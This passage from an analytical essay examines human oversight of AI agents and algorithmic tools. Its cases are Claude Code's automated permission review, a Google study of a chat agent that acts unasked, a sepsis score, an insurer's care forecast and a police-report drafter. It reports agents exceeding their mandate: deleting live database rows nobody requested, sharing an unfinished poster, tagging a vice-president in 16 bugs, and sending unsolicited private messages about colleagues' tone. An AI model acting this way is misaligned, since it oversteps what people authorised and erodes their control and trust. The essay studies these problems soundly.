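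Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the experiment. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it advertises that teams using automated review submit about 25% more code changes. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the product resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

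In addition to the experiment, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones.

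The production figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. If there were 10,000 manual and 10,000 automated sessions, with 12 serious harms in each group, and the safety systems flagged 190 of the manual sessions and 500 of the automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both arrangements were equally harmful. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. The figures are consistent with the experiment but provide little additional evidence for its result.

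### Fatigue and reliance in independent research

Researchers knew about both likely problems long before coding agents existed. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms when most of them turn out to be harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system despite signs that it is wrong. Salerno and colleagues review earlier work in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention, and Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. The direction of Anthropic's result is therefore unsurprising.

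*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independently funded experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of these seven actions, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

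The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved. Judging the actions, such as buying a lounge pass, also took no technical knowledge, and some of the overreach was so mild that approving it was hardly a mistake (88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight). Still, people can evidently exercise judgment through approval prompts if the prompts are few and readable, though even then Yan's participants approved about 40% of the unrequested actions.

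In a second group, a model first reviewed the 18 actions and approved 8 without asking the participant. It referred the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant, who made the final decision. These participants saw fewer prompts than the first group, which saw all 18, but blocked slightly less, 53.9%. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more discerning, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

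A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" in 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreach. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, which suggests that self-reports are a poor measure of users' actual control.

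Automation bias becomes the larger worry once software does most of the checking. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and are less likely to notice when something goes wrong. A user who gets an alert from the check once a week may assume that everything it let through was safe. Yan also cites an outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

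### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Automated review stayed optional at first for large organizations on the Enterprise plan and for customers using the model through cloud providers, to give administrators time to consider it. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps and would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

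| Decision | With manual approval | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a single action goes ahead | The user | The check, or the user if the agent asks her or the check keeps blocking it |
| What counts as too dangerous | The user, case by case | Anthropic, with prohibitions that an organization can add |
| Which arrangement a new user starts with | Anthropic, unless an administrator has chosen | Anthropic, unless an administrator has chosen |
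| Whether to stop the agent midway | The user | The user |

Anthropic gained the most agency. It had always decided which actions triggered an approval prompt, but it now also determines how most of those prompts are answered, and it can change how they are answered for every customer at once. As with the analyst's instructions at the refund desk, one mistake then recurs in every similar case.

Administrators have the same powers as before, but those powers now have more effect on how agent actions are reviewed. An administrator can set the default for a whole organization, forbid certain actions outright, or turn automated review off. Garner Health, for instance, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees. Under manual approval, an administrator who wanted careful review could only urge people to read the prompts.

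Individual users lost a say over the agent's actions that they had used in about 3% of prompts. They can regain it by returning to manual approval, and they can still interrupt the agent. But the prompts also showed attentive users what the agent was doing, which they now have to check for themselves. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when changing high-stakes production systems, so users must recognize beforehand which work is high-stakes. This is difficult when the danger comes from something the agent does unexpectedly.

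*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 academic proposals for permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, not including Claude Code. The commercial agents often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little transparency or control. They did let users change their permissions over time, which most of the academic proposals neglected.

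The developer remained responsible for the agent's commands after the check replaced her manual approval. If it lets a harmful command through, her employer will probably still ask her about it, even though she never saw it. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. She also risked blame under manual approval, and the risk was arguably worse then because the record would show that she had clicked "approve".

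### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act separately requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

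None of this requires a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued against such requirements in February, saying they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that position, but the experiments support it, and Article 14 is compatible with it. An organization that only installs an approval button, however, will find little support in the same article. An overseer needs to understand an action to decide whether to refuse it, and Passi and Singh found that the agents they observed more readily offered users ways to intervene than ways to understand what the agent had done.

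The EU AI Act's human oversight duty does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the proposed amendment, lists human oversight among the requirements that would be delayed. The amendment is now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and policing, start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by sector-specific safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

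An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, while a coding agent that writes ordinary business software is unlikely to. A recruiter who has to approve 200 of the agent's rankings a day has the formal power to overrule each one. Whether she can oversee the agent effectively depends on how long she has for each ranking, what she can see of the reasons behind it, and how her manager responds when she falls behind.

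## An AI agent as a member of workplace teams

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands has asked it for something, but an agent in a team's group chat can act without a request from anyone, and its actions affect colleagues who have never given it a task. In September 2026, Qadri and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published a study of people at a large technology company who share their chats with such an agent. The researchers call it Team Agent. People in the study described several problems, including unanswered calls for help.

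### What Team Agent could see and do

More than 20 teams, including research, product and technical support teams, used Team Agent over five months. It produced more than 11,000 responses, which would be about five per team per working day if every team had used it for the whole period.

The developers wanted the agent to take over some of the coordination that teams do in the background. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings, summarize conversations and search the company's documents and code. Colleagues could make requests by mentioning the agent by name. It could also act on what it read, for example by filing a bug report after people discussed a fault. The developers instructed it to be friendly, and it could respond with an emoji instead of words.

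Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. Several people shared control over what it did with that access.

| What the agent could do | Who could limit it, and how |
|---|---|
| Read the team's files and bug reports | The team's administrator chose the default folders, and members could change access to individual files |
| Take part in a group chat | The team could adjust its instructions or remove it from the chat |
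| Start a private conversation | The team could list the members who had agreed to this |
| Remember earlier conversations | The developers gave each team's agent its own memory and kept private conversations out of the group's |
| Read a particular message, document or bug | Team members could add the tag "#NoAgent" |

The developers meant Team Agent to do real work, but they also gave it a wide range of unrequested behaviors to see how people would react. The researchers used it as a technology probe, to learn about teamwork rather than to evaluate a finished product. A study like this can identify kinds of problems, but it can't show how often a more restrained product would cause them. Claude Tag, a commercial agent for the chat program Slack, acts without being asked only if a customer enables its "ambient" behavior, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026).

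Three of the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. They deliberately included people who had a good opinion of the agent and people who had a bad one. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers. Eight had used the agent for a month or less, including four who had used it for only a week. The study identifies participants by number, P1 to P17, so readers can see how many people each finding is based on.

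### Outdated documents and an unfinished poster

A team's shared folder usually contains current plans alongside old drafts and abandoned ideas. Team members know which is which, often without any label. Team Agent treated all the files as equally current. P1 recalled that the agent compared documents, mistook differences between versions for errors, and left many comments saying that something was wrong or needed an update. The next morning, developers found the notifications, opened the documents, and lost working time.

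Before the agent arrived, an old document stayed wrong until somebody needed it and decided to correct it. The agent's comments took that decision away from people. The comments had much of their effect because the notification software alerts people to a comment whether or not a person wrote it. In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Engineers tag someone when a bug needs that person's attention, and most would hesitate to tag a vice-president in even one. Presumably the bug tracker had no limit on tags because employees' caution had made one unnecessary.

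In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble in their own workspace at Microsoft Research. They stored their goals, specifications and meeting transcripts where people and agents could use them. The agents consulted the written goals first. But the team's thinking developed in meetings and during work, and the team often did not update the written goals. Some of the newer thinking was in the transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and people could not easily tell what an agent had taken into account.

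They also studied a machine-learning team, whose members said that agents increased the team's output and widened the gap between that output and what any one person understood. These are small cases, and in one of them the researchers studied themselves. Still, the cases involve other agents and teams, so the problem with outdated documents is probably not limited to Team Agent.

A scientific team in the same study found a partial remedy. Its agent asked structured questions one at a time before beginning an analysis, and the team often answered them together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement that the team's shared documents had not revealed. However, much of the discussion that settled such disagreements never reached the files, so the agent could not use it later.

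Knowing what a document is for also includes knowing who should see it. P4 had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, P4 said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show it. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. The agent probably broke no access rule, since the folder belonged to the team. Until then, P4 could rely on colleagues not to look for the poster, or to ask first. P4 could have tagged the file to keep the agent out, but only if they had foreseen that the agent might share it.

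Stricter rules have their own drawbacks. The developers had kept private conversations with the agent out of its group memory, which P9 found made it less useful, because a good program manager listens to things in confidence and then acts on them tactfully in the group. Others worried about too much sharing. P8 did not want what an agent learned in a space for 20 people to surface in one for 1,500. P11 pointed out that even engineers sometimes can't tell which information they should share widely. Some people protected confidences themselves by moving conversations about hiring to places the agent could not see.

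### Who answers a call for help

P4 called the missing help a "bystander effect", the psychologists' term for people's tendency to help less when others are present. Bystanders may each assume that someone else will act, and in P4's chat, the agent's reaction to a thread gave colleagues a specific reason to assume this. P2 described a similar confusion. People use emoji reactions to show that they have seen a message or that someone has dealt with it, and the agent's reactions made these signals harder to read. Only P4 reported that colleagues had stopped answering.

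A colleague's thumbs-up on a request is useful partly because it commits her to act. If she then ignores the request, the person who asked can complain, and others may trust her less. The agent can leave a thumbs-up without making that commitment. Qadri and colleagues recommend visual markers that distinguish an agent's actions in a chat from a person's. These would be easy to add and should help, although colleagues could still wrongly assume that the agent was working on the request.

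A laboratory experiment makes P4's account more plausible. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a study in which 33 small groups of students discussed whether to send a rescue team up a mountain. In 16 groups, an AI took the place of one of the three members. It talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. The two students in those groups responded less to each other and felt they belonged less than students in all-human groups. But nobody in the study was asking colleagues for help, and the students had no history of working together. The students with an AI may also have felt they belonged less partly because their group had one fewer human.

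The company could test P4's account by switching off the agent's reactions to a random half of the requests. Just comparing threads where the agent reacted with threads where it didn't could mislead, because it may react to requests that people find hard to answer anyway. If colleagues in the test answered 80 of every 100 requests without a reaction and 60 of every 100 with one, the reactions would be reducing the number of answers by 20 per 100 requests.

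The e-commerce company Shopify reports the opposite experience with its agent, River, which responds when someone mentions it in a public Slack channel and declines private messages. In Shopify's *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), chief executive Tobi Lütke writes that more than 100 people follow the channel where he works with River, and that they add context, help with reviews and learn from watching. Shopify's engineers counted 59,918 sessions with River in 30 days. They say that in a typical good session, a second person joins the thread to add a constraint or change the direction.

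River's design could explain the contrast in two ways. People have to summon River, so it is less likely to leave a stray reaction on a request meant for colleagues. They can also see what it is doing, so they have less need to guess. However, this is a company's flattering account of its own product. It gives no figures for how often a second person joins in. It also leaves out employees who may have stopped asking questions because the whole company could read them, though Lütke says that working in public felt odd at first.

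### Private messages and the list of people who agreed

Team Agent also commented on how people spoke to one another. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and sent a private message objecting to the joke's language and mood. This "freaked" P7 out, though the study is inconsistent about whether P7 or a teammate received the message. P2 felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent. P13 had tried to make the team's chat a place for candid conversation and said the agent's presence undermined this. P7 thought the team might be using the chat less, but nobody measured this.

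Before the agent was introduced, anyone who disliked a joke had to decide whether objecting was worth an awkward conversation. This discouraged some petty complaints and probably some justified ones. The agent faces no awkwardness, so it can object every time. Some participants responded by setting up chats without it. The agent's messages about tone can't explain all of these moves, since P10 mentioned sensitive subjects such as hiring and P13 wanted to preserve a sense of autonomy. In Latour's terms, the agent-free chats are an anti-programme. They also keep from the agent conversations it needs to coordinate the team, and they may leave out some colleagues.

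P2 objected to receiving any private messages from the agent and didn't remember "anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it". Yet the developers had designed such messages to be opt-in. Each member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined the team, and the agent could start private conversations only with people listed as having agreed. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the safeguard depended on how a team's administrator set up the list and explained it, but they do not establish what went wrong in P2's team.

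| What may have happened | Had P2 agreed? | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator listed the whole team without asking | No | The software asks each person before the first message |
| The administrator asked in the group chat and took silence for agreement | No | The software requires an explicit answer |
| P2 agreed but expected messages about meetings | Only in part | The request describes the kinds of message, including comments on tone |
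| P2 agreed and forgot | Yes | The first message says when P2 agreed and how to stop further ones |

In all four cases the software allows the message because P2's name is on the list, and it cannot check how the name got there. An engineer who tested the list would find that it worked even if P2 had never consented. The developers had delegated enforcement to the software and obtaining consent to an administrator, who had other work and perhaps little idea what the messages would contain.

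Asking each person directly would avoid depending on the administrator, but people might still not feel free to refuse. P13 described the agent as "thrust upon us", even though every team member had to sign an agreement first. If the whole team is waiting for one signature, or a manager is enthusiastic about the agent, some people will probably sign reluctantly. Claude Tag's administrators also decide which channels and tools the agent can use, and they can view a log of everything it has done. Such a log would record that the agent had messaged P2, but not whether P2 had wanted it to.

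### What the agent did well

P1, who described the morning of unwanted comments, also called Team Agent a "lifesaver". Others credited it with handling routine administration, keeping track of projects and connecting related work. P5 had sent a design document to a technical lead, who lost it in the chat. A month later the lead asked Team Agent for a good design document, and it found P5's, which the lead approved. P7 said the agent had found a bug in a way no human would have tried. P8 liked how it asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move their discussion to a side thread.

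Only some of these benefits required the agent to act unasked. The lead asked for the document, so an agent that acts only on request could have found it too. But the agent found the bug and calmed the crowded channel without being asked. Qadri and colleagues observe that this freedom to act unasked led to both the agent's greatest successes and its most serious failures. In P7's account, the agent that found the obscure bug had also cluttered documents with mistaken diagnoses.

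The study can't show whether the agent saved more time than it wasted, because nobody recorded the hours. For example, if a developer lost an hour to unnecessary comments and the agent otherwise saved them five minutes a day, they would need 12 working days to make up the loss. The agent may also save time for some people and waste it for others. A manager who asks for a summary saves time, while the developers who have to correct the agent's comments lose it.

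### Earning autonomy in steps

Many participants compared the agent to a new employee. P11 explained that a team gives a junior colleague easy tasks first and more power once they have done these well. Team Agent, however, started with wide powers. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," said P13, who might have accepted the same behavior from an agent that had proved itself. P2 learned early not to trust Team Agent and began to ignore it. Some teams put the agent on probation themselves. P16's team, for example, gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

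Qadri and colleagues propose building this into agents and call the approach "progressive, adaptive autonomy". A team would at first limit what an agent may do unasked, then relax the limits as the agent proved competent. For example, a team might initially let the agent file bugs only on request. Next, the agent could suggest a bug to one engineer, who would decide whether to file it. Later, it could file bugs by itself but not tag anyone outside the team. Under these limits, the vice-president would have received no tags, and the engineers would have learned how good the agent's judgment was from suggestions they could easily reject.

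The comparison with a new employee is weaker when the team judges what else the agent can do from its past successes. P3 noted that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, which is unusual in people. A junior engineer who files 50 sensible bug reports has probably also learned not to pester executives, but the same reports from an agent are little evidence of its tact, so it would need to earn permission separately for each kind of action. An update to the model could also make the earlier record unreliable. Keeping that record adds work for people like P3, who already felt obliged to watch the agent's every action.

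Teams also need to see what the agent has learned. P14 said the agent agreed to respond less when asked, but P14 had no idea what had changed in its memory. Shopify's employees can write instructions for River in files that others can read. According to Shopify, River's merge rate, apparently the share of its proposed code changes that employees accept, rose from 36% to 77% in two months without a change of model. The company credits people who noticed where River got stuck and wrote down the information it had lacked. Other improvements may have contributed, but a team can at least inspect and correct written instructions.

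It is harder to decide when to give an agent more freedom if people's opinions of it don't match its effects on the team. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi et al., 2026) followed 17 student teams that worked for five weeks with an agent that decided when to speak. In some teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in others a supportive version drew in quieter members. Teams with the supportive version rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. Yet they rated the agent as less helpful throughout. A manager who relied on helpfulness ratings might have restricted the supportive agent while the team's collaboration was improving.

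The evidence for this reversal is modest. Sessions lasted about ten minutes, the main analysis covered four of them, and the researchers measured collaboration with three survey questions. But helpfulness ratings followed the agent's behavior from session to session more than students' earlier attitudes to AI, which supports the idea that agents can earn trust. This finding also suggests caution about the Team Agent interviews, since the four people who had used the agent for only a week might have answered differently after five months.

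### Tool or teammate

Participants disagreed about how deferential even a trusted agent should be. P10 wanted it to challenge people as a good program manager would. P5 appreciated a message that their work had drifted from the team's plan. P2 thought feedback was a manager's job and should never come from an agent, and P6 would strongly dislike career advice from one. Interviewees in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) were similarly divided over AI that moved from supporting coordination to directing it.

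These preferences do not consistently match whether people see the agent as a tool or a teammate. P14's team called it a teammate and gave it a name and female pronouns. P1 insisted that "my teammates are humans", but as a manager could imagine welcoming the agent's criticism if no colleague dared to speak up.

Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "teammate" as labels for Team Agent. A tool's user starts it, sets its limits and answers for the result, but Team Agent started work that nobody had requested. A teammate has a reputation to protect and can feel ashamed of a mistake, which gives others a way to hold them to account that they lack with the agent. Qadri and colleagues prefer to call the agent a "non-human organizational actor" and want organizations to specify who is responsible for what it does.

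An experiment suggests that labels can also affect how carefully people check an agent's work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 human-resources and finance managers identical drafts containing deliberate errors, and told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The AI employee was named ALEX-3, according to the experiment's plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

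The researchers detected no significant effect of the label on their main measures across all the managers, but they did find one among the 23% whose organizations already listed AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. When these managers thought an AI employee rather than an AI tool had written the drafts, they caught 16% fewer errors (a drop of 7 percentage points) and requested additional review 44% more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

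The effect appeared in a group of only about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label if the researchers divided them evenly, so the result needs replicating. The consulting firm BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article on the same research, reports an 18% drop and describes those affected simply as "managers", which makes the finding sound broader than it does in the draft. Matthew Kropp, who worked on both the draft and the article, told Fortune (2026) that he was not advising companies against naming their agents or putting them on the organization chart, and argued for clearly defined roles.

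A manager who feels less responsible may still get the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can lead others to see the employee as mainly responsible. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found that some remained accountable for outcomes that an AI system had largely decided. These studies covered different people and systems, but together they suggest that calling an agent an employee could make its supervisor less careful without protecting her from the consequences.

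### How much the interviews can establish

The Team Agent study took place in one company whose employees were used to trying out new AI, and it relied on what they remembered and chose to tell interviewers. The agent and its users had exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns, but the researchers did not use these logs to measure changes in the teams. They acknowledge that they did not directly study whether people spoke less freely or used their chats less. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the episodes occurred than of how common or lasting they were.

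Some of Team Agent's developers also co-wrote the study. To limit their influence, the company brought in separate researchers after the deployment. These researchers alone recruited the participants, designed the interviews, analyzed the answers and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the findings and anonymized quotations. They later reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description. The interviewers told participants about this separation to encourage them to speak openly.

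The arrangement gave participants some protection, but they were still criticizing a company project to researchers from the developers' own organization. This probably softened their complaints, though the paper still contains many harsh ones. The developers' contribution matters more in the dispute over private messages, because they helped describe the safeguard that P2 did not remember. A dated record of who added P2's name to the list, and on what basis, could have settled whether the administrator had asked.

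## Discretion and responsibility in hospitals, insurance and policing

Hospitals, insurers and police departments usually keep better records than a team that relies on a group chat, and a court can order them to hand those records over. That makes it easier to trace who decided what, if someone kept the relevant record. This section examines a hospital's risk score, an insurer's forecast of how long a patient will need care, and a program that drafts police reports. None of these tools is an AI agent, because each only advises or drafts, and a person is supposed to take the next step. That person's actual discretion depends more on the consequences they face for disagreeing with the software than on the software itself.

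### The nurses who carried a score to the doctors

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. It is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but it is easy to mistake for other illnesses, and experts who review the same patient records often disagree about who has it. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Sepsis Watch to find patients with sepsis in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital. The paper is largely an insiders' account, although Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, conducted interviews and observed the work.

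Every hour, a model uses each patient's electronic record to estimate the chance that the patient will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. An iPad app shows patients above 60% in red and those who already meet the criteria in black. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team watches the app from another part of the building and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about everyone in red or black. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If treatment goes ahead, the nurse tracks the dozens of steps that federal guidelines call for over the next six hours. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose or treat patients, or to move a patient off the app's first page before speaking to the doctor.

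Duke gave a nurse this job because an earlier system without one had failed. That system displayed warnings in the electronic record, more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff canceled 86% of them. The new model also raised many false alarms. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, reports that about 7 patients a day were at high risk during the six-month pilot and 14 met the criteria. Only one in five patients above the 60% threshold turned out to have sepsis, so five or six of the seven daily high-risk warnings would have been false. Without the nurses, staff might have canceled many of the new model's warnings too, although the older system used a different score.

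The designers had planned the phone calls, but the nurses worked out some of what made them work. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses had started reading a patient's chart before they called, so that they could mention, for example, that the doctor had already ordered antibiotics. One said she wanted to show that this was not "a cold call". The nurses also asked whether it was a good time, avoided shift changes, and waited until they could discuss several patients in one call.

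The nurses had reason to be tactful, because the calls reversed the usual chain of command and many of them had never worked with the doctors they were calling. One nurse's first reaction to the plan was "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

Doctors also asked the nurses why a score was high. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the Duke nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The developers had not tried to make the model explain its scores, partly because doctors cannot fully explain sepsis either. But a doctor needs a reason to start treatment, and the nurse had to piece one together from the chart. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that turning a score into a clinical decision that someone could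 justify took considerable work.

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work" in Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They argue that a new tool breaks existing hierarchies and routes of information, and someone has to repair them before the tool can be useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which is often hidden and undervalued. The app recorded that a patient had moved from one page to another, but it would not have shown that the nurse had spent an hour trying to reach a doctor who was resuscitating someone else.

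It is hard to say how much of Sepsis Watch's success came from the score. Hospital managers told the researchers that care had improved dramatically, but this was before the clinical trial's results were out. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped simply by reminding doctors about sepsis. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about picturing the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs, "looking down on me", and waiting for the phone to ring. Another complained that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures, which suggests that the model was sometimes responding to the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis.

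*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a different model, also suggests that it matters who delivers an alert. In-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced the model. Nurses reported alerting a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. However, nurses may have passed on the most obvious cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Duke could test whether the calls themselves speed up treatment by having nurses phone doctors for a few weeks about patients chosen by an older score. If treatment sped up as much as it did with the newer model, most of the improvement would be due to the calls.

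Relying on nurses also had drawbacks. Some nurses waited for more test results before phoning doctors because they were uneasy about flagging a patient whose record was almost empty. Hao reports that nurses decided to make one call a day about several patients, timed for when doctors were least busy. But a warning about the next four hours is much less useful if a nurse holds it until the evening. Doctors still found the calls disruptive, and according to the nurses, some doctors feared a malpractice suit if they dismissed a warning and the patient then developed sepsis.

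After the interviews, the team stopped requiring the nurse to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. The change spared doctors some interruptions. It also gave the nurse a new decision, because she had to judge from the chart whether the doctor had "clearly" ruled out sepsis.

### When a forecast becomes a target

Duke's doctors could reject a warning over the phone, but staff who worked with nH Predict may have had much less room to disagree. The tool estimates how long a patient leaving the hospital will need post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. NaviHealth, the company behind it, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans' government-funded health benefits. An insurer that pays for nursing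 home care by the day saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to STAT, internal documents showed that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours, so an employee who thinks the patient needs two more days would exceed the margin tenfold.

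The goal would be looser if managers applied it to an employee's average. With 50 patients and an average projection of 20 days, she would have ten extra days to divide among them, and could give one patient more time by sending another home early. In either case, managers would be evaluating her against the projections she was supposed to assess.

Such a goal would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If employees end stays on the projected day, a forecast of 20 days will match the actual stay even when the patient goes home too weak to climb the stairs. To find out whether the forecasts were good, an investigator would need evidence other than length of stay, such as how many patients soon returned to the hospital.

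The insurer disputes this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, a health-industry news outlet, that the tool was not used to make coverage determinations. The spokesperson called it a guide for telling providers and families what care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

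The company's account and STAT's could both be true. A doctor could sign every denial under Medicare's criteria, and so make each decision on paper, while the employees who prepared the cases worked toward the projected date. Establishing whether this happened would require records of how often employees departed from the projection and what happened to those who did.

A lawsuit may produce such records. Families of two deceased members sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the algorithm to wrongfully deny care. According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, the judge dismissed several claims in February 2025 but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts.

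The contract claim concerns whether software replaced people in making coverage decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that, according to the plaintiffs, the plan's materials stated that clinicians would make these decisions. If so, the plaintiffs have to show that the company did not provide the kind of decision-maker it had promised, but they do not have to prove that the forecasts were bad.

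On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or some of the documents sought in six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action.

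In August the insurer asked to add a "filed-rate" defense, which limits lawsuits over prices a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. These disputes are procedural, and the court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts about an AI with "a 90% error rate". That description is misleading because the complaint's figure covers only denials that patients appealed. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win, the reversal rate is 90%, but only nine denials are known to be wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the 990 denials that nobody appealed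 could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The figure also measures the company's decisions, whatever part the software played in them.

### The police report and its missing draft

Courts can order an insurer to hand over records only if it has kept them. With Draft One, a program for writing police reports, the most informative record used to disappear within minutes. Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, introduced the program in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for missing details. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text, adds what the microphone could not pick up, and confirms that the report is accurate. A supervisor then reviews it like any other report. Prosecutors may use it to decide on charges, and the officer may have to defend it in court long after she has forgotten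 the incident.

The officer keeps her authority over the text throughout this process, but she now starts from a finished narrative instead of her memory and notes. Omissions are harder for her to notice than false sentences because they leave nothing on the page to check. If a man silently held up his empty hands, for example, the transcript won't show it, and the report will mention it only if the officer remembers to add it. The supervisor reads a fluent account and cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote, which she checked, and which she left in without checking.

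Comparing the software's draft with the final report would help. However, *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency*, a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, found that the program did not save its drafts. The officer copied the text into her report, and the draft disappeared when she closed the window. The EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

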